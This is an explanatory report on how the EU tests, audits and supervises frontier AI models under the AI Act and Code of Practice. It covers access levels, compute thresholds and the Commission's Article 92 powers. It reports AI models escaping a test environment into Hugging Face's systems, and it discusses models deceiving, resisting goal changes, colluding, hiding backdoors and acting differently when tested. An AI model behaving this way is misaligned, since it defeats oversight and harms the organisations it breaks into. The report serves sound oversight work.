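# Building European capacity to test, audit and monitor frontier AI models

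## Evaluating, auditing and verifying frontier AI models: the terms and the European rules

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Such models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The European Union regulates them through the AI Act, a regulation of June 2024. Under the Act, the companies that develop the most capable models must test them for serious dangers and reduce any they find. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises those companies through its AI Office.

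Unless the Commission can obtain its own evidence, it has to judge frontier models largely on evidence from the companies that sell them. These developers, most of them outside Europe, run most of the tests, choose which results to publish and often hear of an accident before any authority does. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The outlet also reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, from the American developer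 Anthropic.

### Evaluation, audit and verification

Suppose a developer says that its new model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. An outsider who doubts this can evaluate the model, audit the company or verify a particular statement.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. For example, an evaluator might give the model realistic hacking tasks on a practice network, or measure how far novices get with the model's help. The result is a finding about the model under the conditions of that test.

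An audit examines the company as well as its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor would ask which version of the model the company tested, whether the company's own safety policy called for a harder test, whether anyone left out an unwelcome result, and who decided that the evidence was good enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released, and because testing a model doesn't show whether someone could steal it.

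Verification is the narrower task of establishing that one specific claim is true without relying on the word of whoever made it. If a developer reports that its model solved 4 of 50 break-in tasks, a verifier would want to rerun the same tasks on the same model and see proof that it is the model on sale. Verifying the score would not show whether those 50 tasks were a sensible measure of danger.

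Current practice often falls short of verification in this sense. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). An attestation gives the evaluator some context, but the evaluator still has to rely on the company's word.

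### Kinds of evaluation

The word "cannot" in the developer's announcement is ambiguous. The model may lack the skill, it may have the skill but refuse to use it for an attack, or a separate filter may catch the request before the model answers. Evaluators use different tests for these cases.

A capability evaluation measures what the model can do when someone tries hard to get the best out of it. In the cyber example, the tasks might be to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, and combine several such steps. Evaluators prefer a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or additional training. The Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies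 can use to show they comply with the Act, sets a minimum standard for elicitation. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code undertake to elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might realistically misuse it.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to make it cause harm. The Code's examples include deception, disregard for the law, resistance to changes in its goals, and collusion with other AI models. For cyber risk, an evaluator might give the model an ordinary programming job and watch whether it breaks into a system it has no permission to use in order to finish. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's scientific service, warns that high capability does not always mean high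 risk, and that a model with unremarkable general scores may still have dangerous tendencies.

If the developer's claim rests on refusals and filters, the relevant test is a safeguard evaluation, in which the evaluator attacks those protections, for instance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals) or with a little extra training that removes the refusals. Charnock and colleagues point out that reporting results only with safeguards switched on can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. An honest announcement would therefore give results both with and without the safeguards.

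A human uplift study measures people. In the simplest design, researchers divide novices at random into two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary internet access, and set both the same tasks. The uplift is the difference between their success rates:

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate without it)

If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second complete a simulated attack, the uplift is 20 percentage points. An uplift study comes closest to testing the developer's claim, which was about novices. It is slow, because researchers must recruit people, build a safe target and run enough participants to tell a real difference from chance. For biological weapons, nobody can ethically set the real task, so researchers use harmless stand-ins, and readers must judge how well these represent the danger. Uplift studies also become somewhat less useful as models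 become able to act alone. If a model can complete the whole attack from a one-line instruction, a capability evaluation is enough to answer the question about novices.

Much routine testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method. They are cheap and repeatable, but Vanschoren notes that they may miss unforeseen harms and that expert adversaries may get round them. He regards red-teaming, in which human experts attack a model freely, as indispensable. In 2025 he considered cybersecurity testing quite mature but thought the testing of harmful manipulation was at an early stage.

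### How much an evaluator can see

An evaluator's conclusions about a model can depend on what the developer provides. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine access to the model, information about it, and time for the evaluation.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers only, but including helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning, and the option of switching filters off | Standing instructions to the model, topics in the training data, a description of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
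| AL2, "grey-box" | AL1, plus further training on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, word probabilities, and filter responses | AL1, plus tool configurations and detailed accounts of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | AL2, plus full view of the model's internal activity, and the filters themselves | AL2, plus full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

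At AL1 an evaluator can find obvious dangers, but the results depend heavily on how well the evaluator prompts the model. AL2 reduces that dependence. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and an evaluator who can read those probabilities does not have to estimate them from hundreds of repeated answers. Fine-tuning, or further training, can bring out abilities that earlier safety training had suppressed, which gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. At AL3 the evaluator can search the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, for signs that the model is concealing an ability. According to Charnock and colleagues, researchers have found white-box methods most useful on openly available models, but as of January 2026 no external evaluator had piloted them on a closed commercial one.

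The level of access an evaluator needs depends on the test. AL1 with a helpful-only version of the model allows a basic capability evaluation, and AL2 allows a much firmer one. The model's written reasoning helps in a propensity evaluation, but only white-box access lets the evaluator check whether good behaviour matches the model's internal processes. An evaluator of safeguards needs the model as customers will get it, and gains a great deal from AL2 because filter responses show which layer stopped an attack. An uplift study can be done with black-box access, and its main constraint is time. Ample access of one kind does not make up for too little of another. For example, Charnock and colleagues observe that a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) is very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator who has read all the documentation.

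Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator who can read a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its architecture, and one who tests for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Deeper access also takes up staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these problems by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site, and they consider AL2 "clearly within reach". The access evaluators received at the time was well below that level. External evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the Code of Practice, with AL1 as the minimum, but they concede that the Code leaves room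 for disagreement.

### Which models the European rules cover

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current wording.

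Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model.

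Because capability is hard to measure, Article 51 contains a shortcut. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows otherwise, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that computers perform on numbers. ("Provider" is the Act's word for the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market.) A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter for each token, a parameter being one of the model's adjustable numbers and a token a word or piece of a word. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would then need

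6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

just over the line. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it or of learning that the model will cross it, so the Commission can hear of a model that is still in training. The provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands.

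The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold of 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. The provider has to make the case for excluding a model above the threshold, but the Commission has to make the case for including one below it, which it can hardly do without test results.

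Critics worry that the threshold could cover too many models and still miss some dangerous ones. The definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the frontier, but the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and they urge the Commission to raise the threshold, set up a quick procedure for contesting it, or consider criteria other than computing power. Vanschoren worries more about dangerous models that general measures overlook. He proposes adding safety benchmarks to the classification and running the expensive tests only on models that pass a capability bar or that companies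 intend for high-risk uses. But he also describes many safety benchmarks as immature, which is a reason not to give them much legal weight soon. The version of the Act in force since the July 2026 amendments keeps the threshold at 10^25 operations.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that adapt someone else's model become providers, with a provider's duties, only in exceptional cases.

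### The four systemic risks

Signatories of the Code must look for systemic risks of any kind, but four are always on the list. The Code describes them as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: a model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, or significantly increases the damage they could do.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
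- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, by finding flaws, writing exploits or multiplying the number of attacks that one group can mount.
- Harmful manipulation: someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

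These risks call for different mixtures of tests. Tests of capability and uplift matter most for weapons, where the worry is what a malicious person could achieve with the model's help. For loss of control, evaluators need to test both abilities and tendencies, since a model that could copy itself but never tries is a different problem from one that tries and fails. The type of risk also affects who can test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says one reason for state bodies to test models is that they can bring national security expertise.

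### Duties, dates and authorities

Providers of models with systemic risk have four duties under Article 55, in addition to the documentation and copyright duties of all providers of general-purpose models. They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A provider may show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, until a harmonised European standard exists, or by other adequate means.

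Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model and does not mention outside testers. Outside testing comes through the Code, under which signatories engage external evaluators in many cases, and through the Commission's power to examine a model.

The main dates, which come mostly from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), are these:

- 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.
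- July 2025: the Commission publishes the final Code of Practice.
- 2 August 2025: the duties for general-purpose models begin to apply. Models released from this date must comply at once.
- 8 July 2026: the EU adopts the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2027: models released before August 2025 must comply.

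The Omnibus attracted attention mainly because it postponed most duties for "high-risk AI systems" to 2027 and 2028. That delay did not change the enforcement date for frontier models, which belong to a separate category. A high-risk system is a product or application in a sensitive use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as examples software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assists in surgery. Even a simple program can be high-risk because of where an employer or a hospital uses it, whereas a frontier model falls into the systemic-risk category because of its capabilities, however it is used.

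Several European bodies help supervise these models. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises their providers; in law, references to the Office are references to the Commission. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, advises the Commission, for example on codes of practice. The scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, ran a pool of 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 who worked on how to classify models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supplies expertise on cyber threats. National authorities in the member states mainly supervise AI systems on their own markets, though providers of frontier models report serious incidents to them too where appropriate.

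### Limits of testing

Every behavioural test covers only a small sample of the situations a model could face. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs 1,000 independent trials has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of seeing no dangerous behaviour. If customers then use the model a million times in similar conditions, they should expect about 100 dangerous events. After 1,000 trials without a dangerous event, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Even this assumes that the trials resemble real use, and they may not resemble use by an attacker, who searches for a situation that triggers the dangerous behaviour.

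A test can also miss a capability that better prompting or better tools would have brought out. Software that lets a model plan, keep notes and retry can change its performance considerably without changing the model itself. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. Testers who get a model to complete a serious attack on a realistic target have shown that it can, while those who fail have shown only that they could not make it do so with their methods in the time they had. The developer's claim in the cyber example rests on a negative result, as do most claims that a model is safe. Evaluators can make such a claim more credible with stronger elicitation, deeper access and more time, but they cannot prove it. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, which would distort the results.

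Audit findings also become outdated quickly because companies constantly adjust models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. In pre-release testing, a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the company puts a different version on the market from the one tested.

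## The Commission's power to examine a model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can test a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access and risks a fine if it refuses. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, together with powers to demand information, order changes and take a model off the EU market. By December the Commission had sent companies many questions but had apparently not ordered a test. Lawyers disagreed about whether it could order a test of a model that had not yet been released.

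### From an alert to a fine

Most supervision is informal. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk says the AI Office tries "technical compliance dialogues" with providers first and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. Dialogue sometimes fell short before August. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including a mandatory summary of their training data.

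The scientific panel can prompt formal action by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90, a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can decide not to act on an alert, and it doesn't need one to act. Companies that build someone else's model into their own products can also lodge complaints, and the Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

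Article 91 lets the Commission ask providers for the documentation they must already draw up and, in the text reproduced by Better Regulation, for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf if the panel shows why it needs the information.

The next power is evaluation. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the Commission must first consult the AI Board. It may then evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

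- to assess whether the provider is meeting its obligations, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model in the systemic-risk category, "in particular" after a qualified alert.

The compliance ground covers every general-purpose model, but the Commission has to ask for information first. The systemic-risk ground has no such condition, so the Commission could go straight to testing if a model on the market looked dangerous. The words "in particular" also allow the Commission to start this kind of evaluation without an alert, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats an alert as the trigger.

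Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand risk reduction only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so this power depends on the power to test. If the provider offers commitments and the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph points out that competition cases work in much the same way.

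Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Christoph gives a lower cap, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access. This seems to be a mistake. A legal briefing on Mondaq applies the 3% cap to those offences too and traces the 1% figure to Article 99, which concerns AI systems.

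Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 allows officials to search a provider's offices. According to Mondaq, however, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it supervises an AI system built by the same company as the underlying model. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model is one such system, so the Office may sometimes learn more about a company by investigating its product than by investigating its model.

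### Access to the model

Article 92 mentions access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026. To obtain access, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for:

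- interfaces, which are enough for many capability tests;
- source code, which would show how the provider's software runs and filters the model;
- weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let evaluators train it further;
- the hosting infrastructure, which would help them judge how well the provider protects the model from theft;
- the means to inspect and modify the system's state during use, so that evaluators could, for example, suppress an internal signal that the model associates with tests and see whether its behaviour changes.

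The Commission's access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and that is not an upper limit. If the provider's researchers use a version without safety training, the Commission could presumably ask for it too. On paper, this goes well beyond the access outside evaluators had received by early 2026.

The main limit is that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. A check on whether a model's filters stop known jailbreaks would hardly justify a demand for its weights. Within that limit, the provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the work, and the Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and volume. Evaluators may need thousands of runs to detect rare behaviour, so a provider could obstruct them with a slow connection without formally refusing access.

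The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging of what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the Commission's test questions might train its next model to answer them. Logs could also reveal sensitive details of weapons-related tests. The draft allowed the Commission to order providers to "disable and remove" such measures, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final version refers only to disabling them.

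### Choosing independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. They must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models, and the regulation lists what the Commission has to consider when it judges this:

- shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources;
- previous appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission;
- contracts with the provider under examination, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

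None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission must take them into account, which leaves it some discretion that it will probably need. People learn to test frontier models mostly by working for or with the companies that build them, and Christoph says there are few qualified independent evaluators. An organisation that tested one developer's model in March under a paid contract would have to explain that contract if the Commission wanted it to test a competitor's model in October. Applying the criterion strictly could exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, while applying it leniently would allow organisations that depend on developers for income to judge those developers.

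The Commission can appoint experts in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and may use the responses to build a standing list, from which it can later choose experts without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules. Once the Commission has doubts about a particular model, it would find experts fastest through a standing list or the panel, since a new call or tender could take longer than the test.

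Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. A provider can object to an expert, but the objection can lead to dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Even then, the Commission does not have to end the appointment. This makes it hard for a provider to delay an evaluation by challenging the experts who carry it out.

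### Urgent measures and the right to reply

The Commission can use its powers to request information, evaluate a model and require measures before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures, including a ban on making the model available on the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. A prima facie finding means that the evidence points to an infringement before a full investigation.

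Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, up from 14 in the draft. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider also gets access to the Commission's file at this point, but normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted documents.

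These rights apply to the fine. The regulation does not provide for an equivalent hearing before the Commission demands access to a model, although the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* describes a more general right to be heard before the Commission takes a measure or decision, except in emergencies.

The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. A request for information or access restarts this period, but the total cannot ordinarily exceed ten years. A test that comes too late to affect a release could therefore still supply evidence for a fine years later.

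### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because the press had reported the requests three days earlier.

Accounts of what the Commission asked also differ. MLex, a news service on regulation, reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had put questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models, and that the more than 30 companies had been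 asked about copyright. These included firms that had not published the required summary of their training data.

Mätzler's account is the more reliable, since she is responsible for the requests. A Commission spokesman told reporters on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests and that the requests covered safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Reporters could easily have concluded that every company had received both sets of questions. Mätzler confirms that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time, so the number of companies that had to answer questions about safety is not public.

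The safety questions, as Virkkunen described them to Euractiv, concerned:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and their legal force is unclear. Mondaq describes requests to model providers as binding and says a company can be fined for ignoring one. According to Euractiv, the Commission would first have to send a second request and could fine the company only if that also went unanswered.

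In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. If their formal answers are also insufficient, the Commission will meet the condition for an evaluation on the compliance ground.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any Article 92 evaluation. In November Virkkunen said that investigations were possible, and that her staff were still analysing the first answers and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission may also not have been ready to test. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September it was still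 working on secure environments in which to examine models itself. European officials did test Anthropic's Mythos during 2026, but through access that Anthropic had offered to ENISA.

Four months is a short time for a regulator. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect but imposed no fines in the first year. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because frontier models change faster than platforms. A developer may well be selling a different model by the time the Commission finishes a year-long inquiry into the first.

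### Models not yet on the market

Under the AI Act, providers do not need the Commission's approval to release an AI model, whereas new medicines need a regulator's approval before anyone can sell them. Providers must evaluate their models and reduce the risks, but they decide when to release them.

The Act offers only weak support for the claim in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models, which exclude models still in research, development or prototyping. Article 2(8) of the Act separately excludes from its scope research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company whose only model is unreleased is also not yet a provider, because it has placed nothing on the market.

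Other parts of the Act apply earlier. Providers can be required to notify the Commission during training that a model will cross the computing threshold. Article 55 requires them to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. They must also start their safety work before release to meet their duties on the first day of sale. But the duty to notify does not give the Commission a right to test, and none of these provisions clearly extends Article 92 to an unreleased model.

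Interim measures are the closest the Commission has to a power to block a model's release, because they include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The phrase could cover a first release, or only further sales of a model already on offer. In either case, the Commission would need prima facie evidence of an infringement. It might have such evidence before release if, for example, a company had failed to notify a model. But it would struggle to show that the company had tested a model inadequately without first getting access to that model. Moreover, the ban appears in an implementing regulation, which sets out how to apply the Act and cannot extend it to models the Act excludes.

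Models used only inside a company are harder to classify. Using a finished model to write a developer's software every day arguably goes beyond research or prototyping. Recital 97 of the Act, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret it, states that the duties should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only helps its developer's staff with research would probably fall outside the rules. If the same model ran part of a service for customers, the developer would find it much harder to claim the exemption.

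Whether the Act covers models still in testing became a practical question in summer 2026, when models escaped from test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, argued that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development and so leave Europeans unprotected. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejected this, saying that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official said more cautiously that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and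 affected the EU market.

On the text alone, the members of parliament have the stronger case about models that have never been released. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially for the first time, and an attack on Hugging Face does not supply anyone with a model. The Commission's reading has some support in the text, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market and the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act's provisions on real-world testing describe planned trials, so they do not fit an escape well. The Commission's reading also has practical appeal, since it would be odd if a company had to answer for a model that misbehaved when a customer used it but not for one that broke into the same customer's servers during a test. The EU courts have yet to decide the question.

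The Commission can avoid much of this dispute when it asks for information. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers because they already sell models in Europe, so the Commission can ask how they secure and test those models, whatever the status of the one that escaped. It could not avoid the dispute if it demanded access to an unreleased model. For a new version of a model already on sale, the outcome might depend on whether the Commission and the company regard it as the same model.

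Timing would make an evaluation before release difficult even if the law clearly allowed one. The Commission would have to consult the AI Board, adopt an access decision and perhaps appoint experts. The evaluation would then take at least 20 business days by the standard of Charnock and colleagues. The company could release the model in the meantime. Article 92 therefore mainly lets the Commission supervise models after they enter the market, with early notice of some models and a narrow emergency power. The Commission depends on the company's cooperation to examine a model before release. Companies have some reason to cooperate, since the Commission could restrict the model once it is on the market.

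### Trade secrets, security and cost

Developers object to deep access for several reasons. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, reported complaints about high costs and intellectual property. But the open letter he cites, which more than 30 companies signed in July 2026, warned against restrictions on openly available models, so it is poor evidence of what industry thinks about Article 92. The objections still deserve an answer, because the Commission can ask for things that companies guard closely.

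The regulation protects trade secrets in some detail. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing them. If the Commission opens proceedings, it must generally keep business secrets out of the documents it discloses. The outside advisers who see unredacted files for a company cannot be its employees. If they take a job with that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have the documents. The Commission can still disclose confidential material if it finds an overriding interest, but it must warn the owner, who has a week to object. However, no confidentiality clause can fully prevent an expert's knowledge of one company's methods from influencing later work for someone else.

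The rules on security are less detailed. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and each additional person with access makes theft a little easier. The regulation requires experts to maintain "appropriate" security protocols but sets no technical minimum for handling weights. It also does not require evaluators to work on the provider's own servers, the arrangement Charnock and colleagues recommend. The Commission could choose that arrangement in each access decision, and it would be the sensible default for access to weights.

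The Commission's power to order a provider to disable logging makes the security problem harder. Companies use logs to detect intruders and reconstruct breaches. If a provider switches them off for an evaluator with employee-level access, it may be unable to tell whether someone has misused the evaluator's account. The Commission can order logging disabled only as far as the evaluation requires. The Commission or a trusted third party could keep the logs instead, which would preserve a record without letting the provider read the test questions. The regulation neither requires nor rules out this arrangement.

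A provider may have to reserve computing capacity, build a secure interface and assign engineers to help the evaluators, and the regulation does not provide for reimbursement. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons, and the requirement that access suit the objectives of the evaluation should rule out the most wasteful demands. For the largest developers, these costs are probably small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. They could be harder for a smaller European provider to bear, whose model the Commission can also evaluate if the provider's answers to an information request are insufficient.

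## External evaluators hired by developers under the Code of Practice

The Commission can rarely test a model before its release, so European supervision at that stage relies heavily on evaluators the developer hires. With two exceptions, companies that have signed the Code of Practice must have independent external evaluators test a new model for systemic risks before they sell it. The company chooses the evaluator, agrees the terms, decides how to respond to the results and sends the AI Office a report.

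According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft of the Code named both the AI Office and third-party evaluators as possible testers of models before release. The final text mentions only evaluators whom the company appoints.

### When a company needs an evaluator

The duty to use external evaluators is in Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full. It is part of the full risk assessment that signatories must complete before they place a model on the market. During development, they can run lighter tests, such as automated ones, without external evaluators.

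Signatories must repeat the full assessment if something seriously weakens their case that the model is safe enough, such as a serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable. They must also update the assessment of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one will replace it within a month. They do not have to redo parts that are still valid.

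The duty to use outside evaluators applies to each systemic risk separately. If only a model's hacking ability has improved, the company might need an outside evaluator for cyber offence but not for chemical weapons.

Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect any confidential information they need to see. To count as independent, they must not depend on the company financially, operationally or managerially, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The Code does not ban payment or define how much income from one company makes an evaluator dependent on it.

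The company must give external evaluators the same kinds of resources as its own testing teams:

- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and past test results;
- enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable in most cases;
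- enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can help find faults that make the model look weaker than it is.

Most of these terms are flexible. The 20 days are an example, so a company can argue that a familiar test needs less time. The words "as appropriate" leave room for a company to refuse access to a model's internals. A firmer rule bars the company from storing or analysing the evaluator's test questions and the model's answers without the evaluator's permission.

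### The exception for similarly safe models

A company does not need an external evaluator for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have completed the full assessment and had its report sent to the AI Office. Second, the company must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the model is the company's own. Third, there must be no other good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

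The new model must then satisfy three tests of its own:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard a small increase that does not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

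If a company's flagship model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks and a new, cheaper version solves 58%, the cheaper version would probably qualify for the exception on cyber risk, but a new flagship that solves 75% would not. The exception therefore rarely covers models that advance the frontier, where outside testing matters most, and it spares companies from paying for repeated tests of weaker models.

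The gap is wider for dangerous tendencies, because the benchmarks measure capabilities and the third test covers only differences that the company knows about. A company could accidentally make a model more deceptive by retraining it, without changing its benchmark scores. If the company's own tests missed the change, the exception would also remove the outside test that might have found it.

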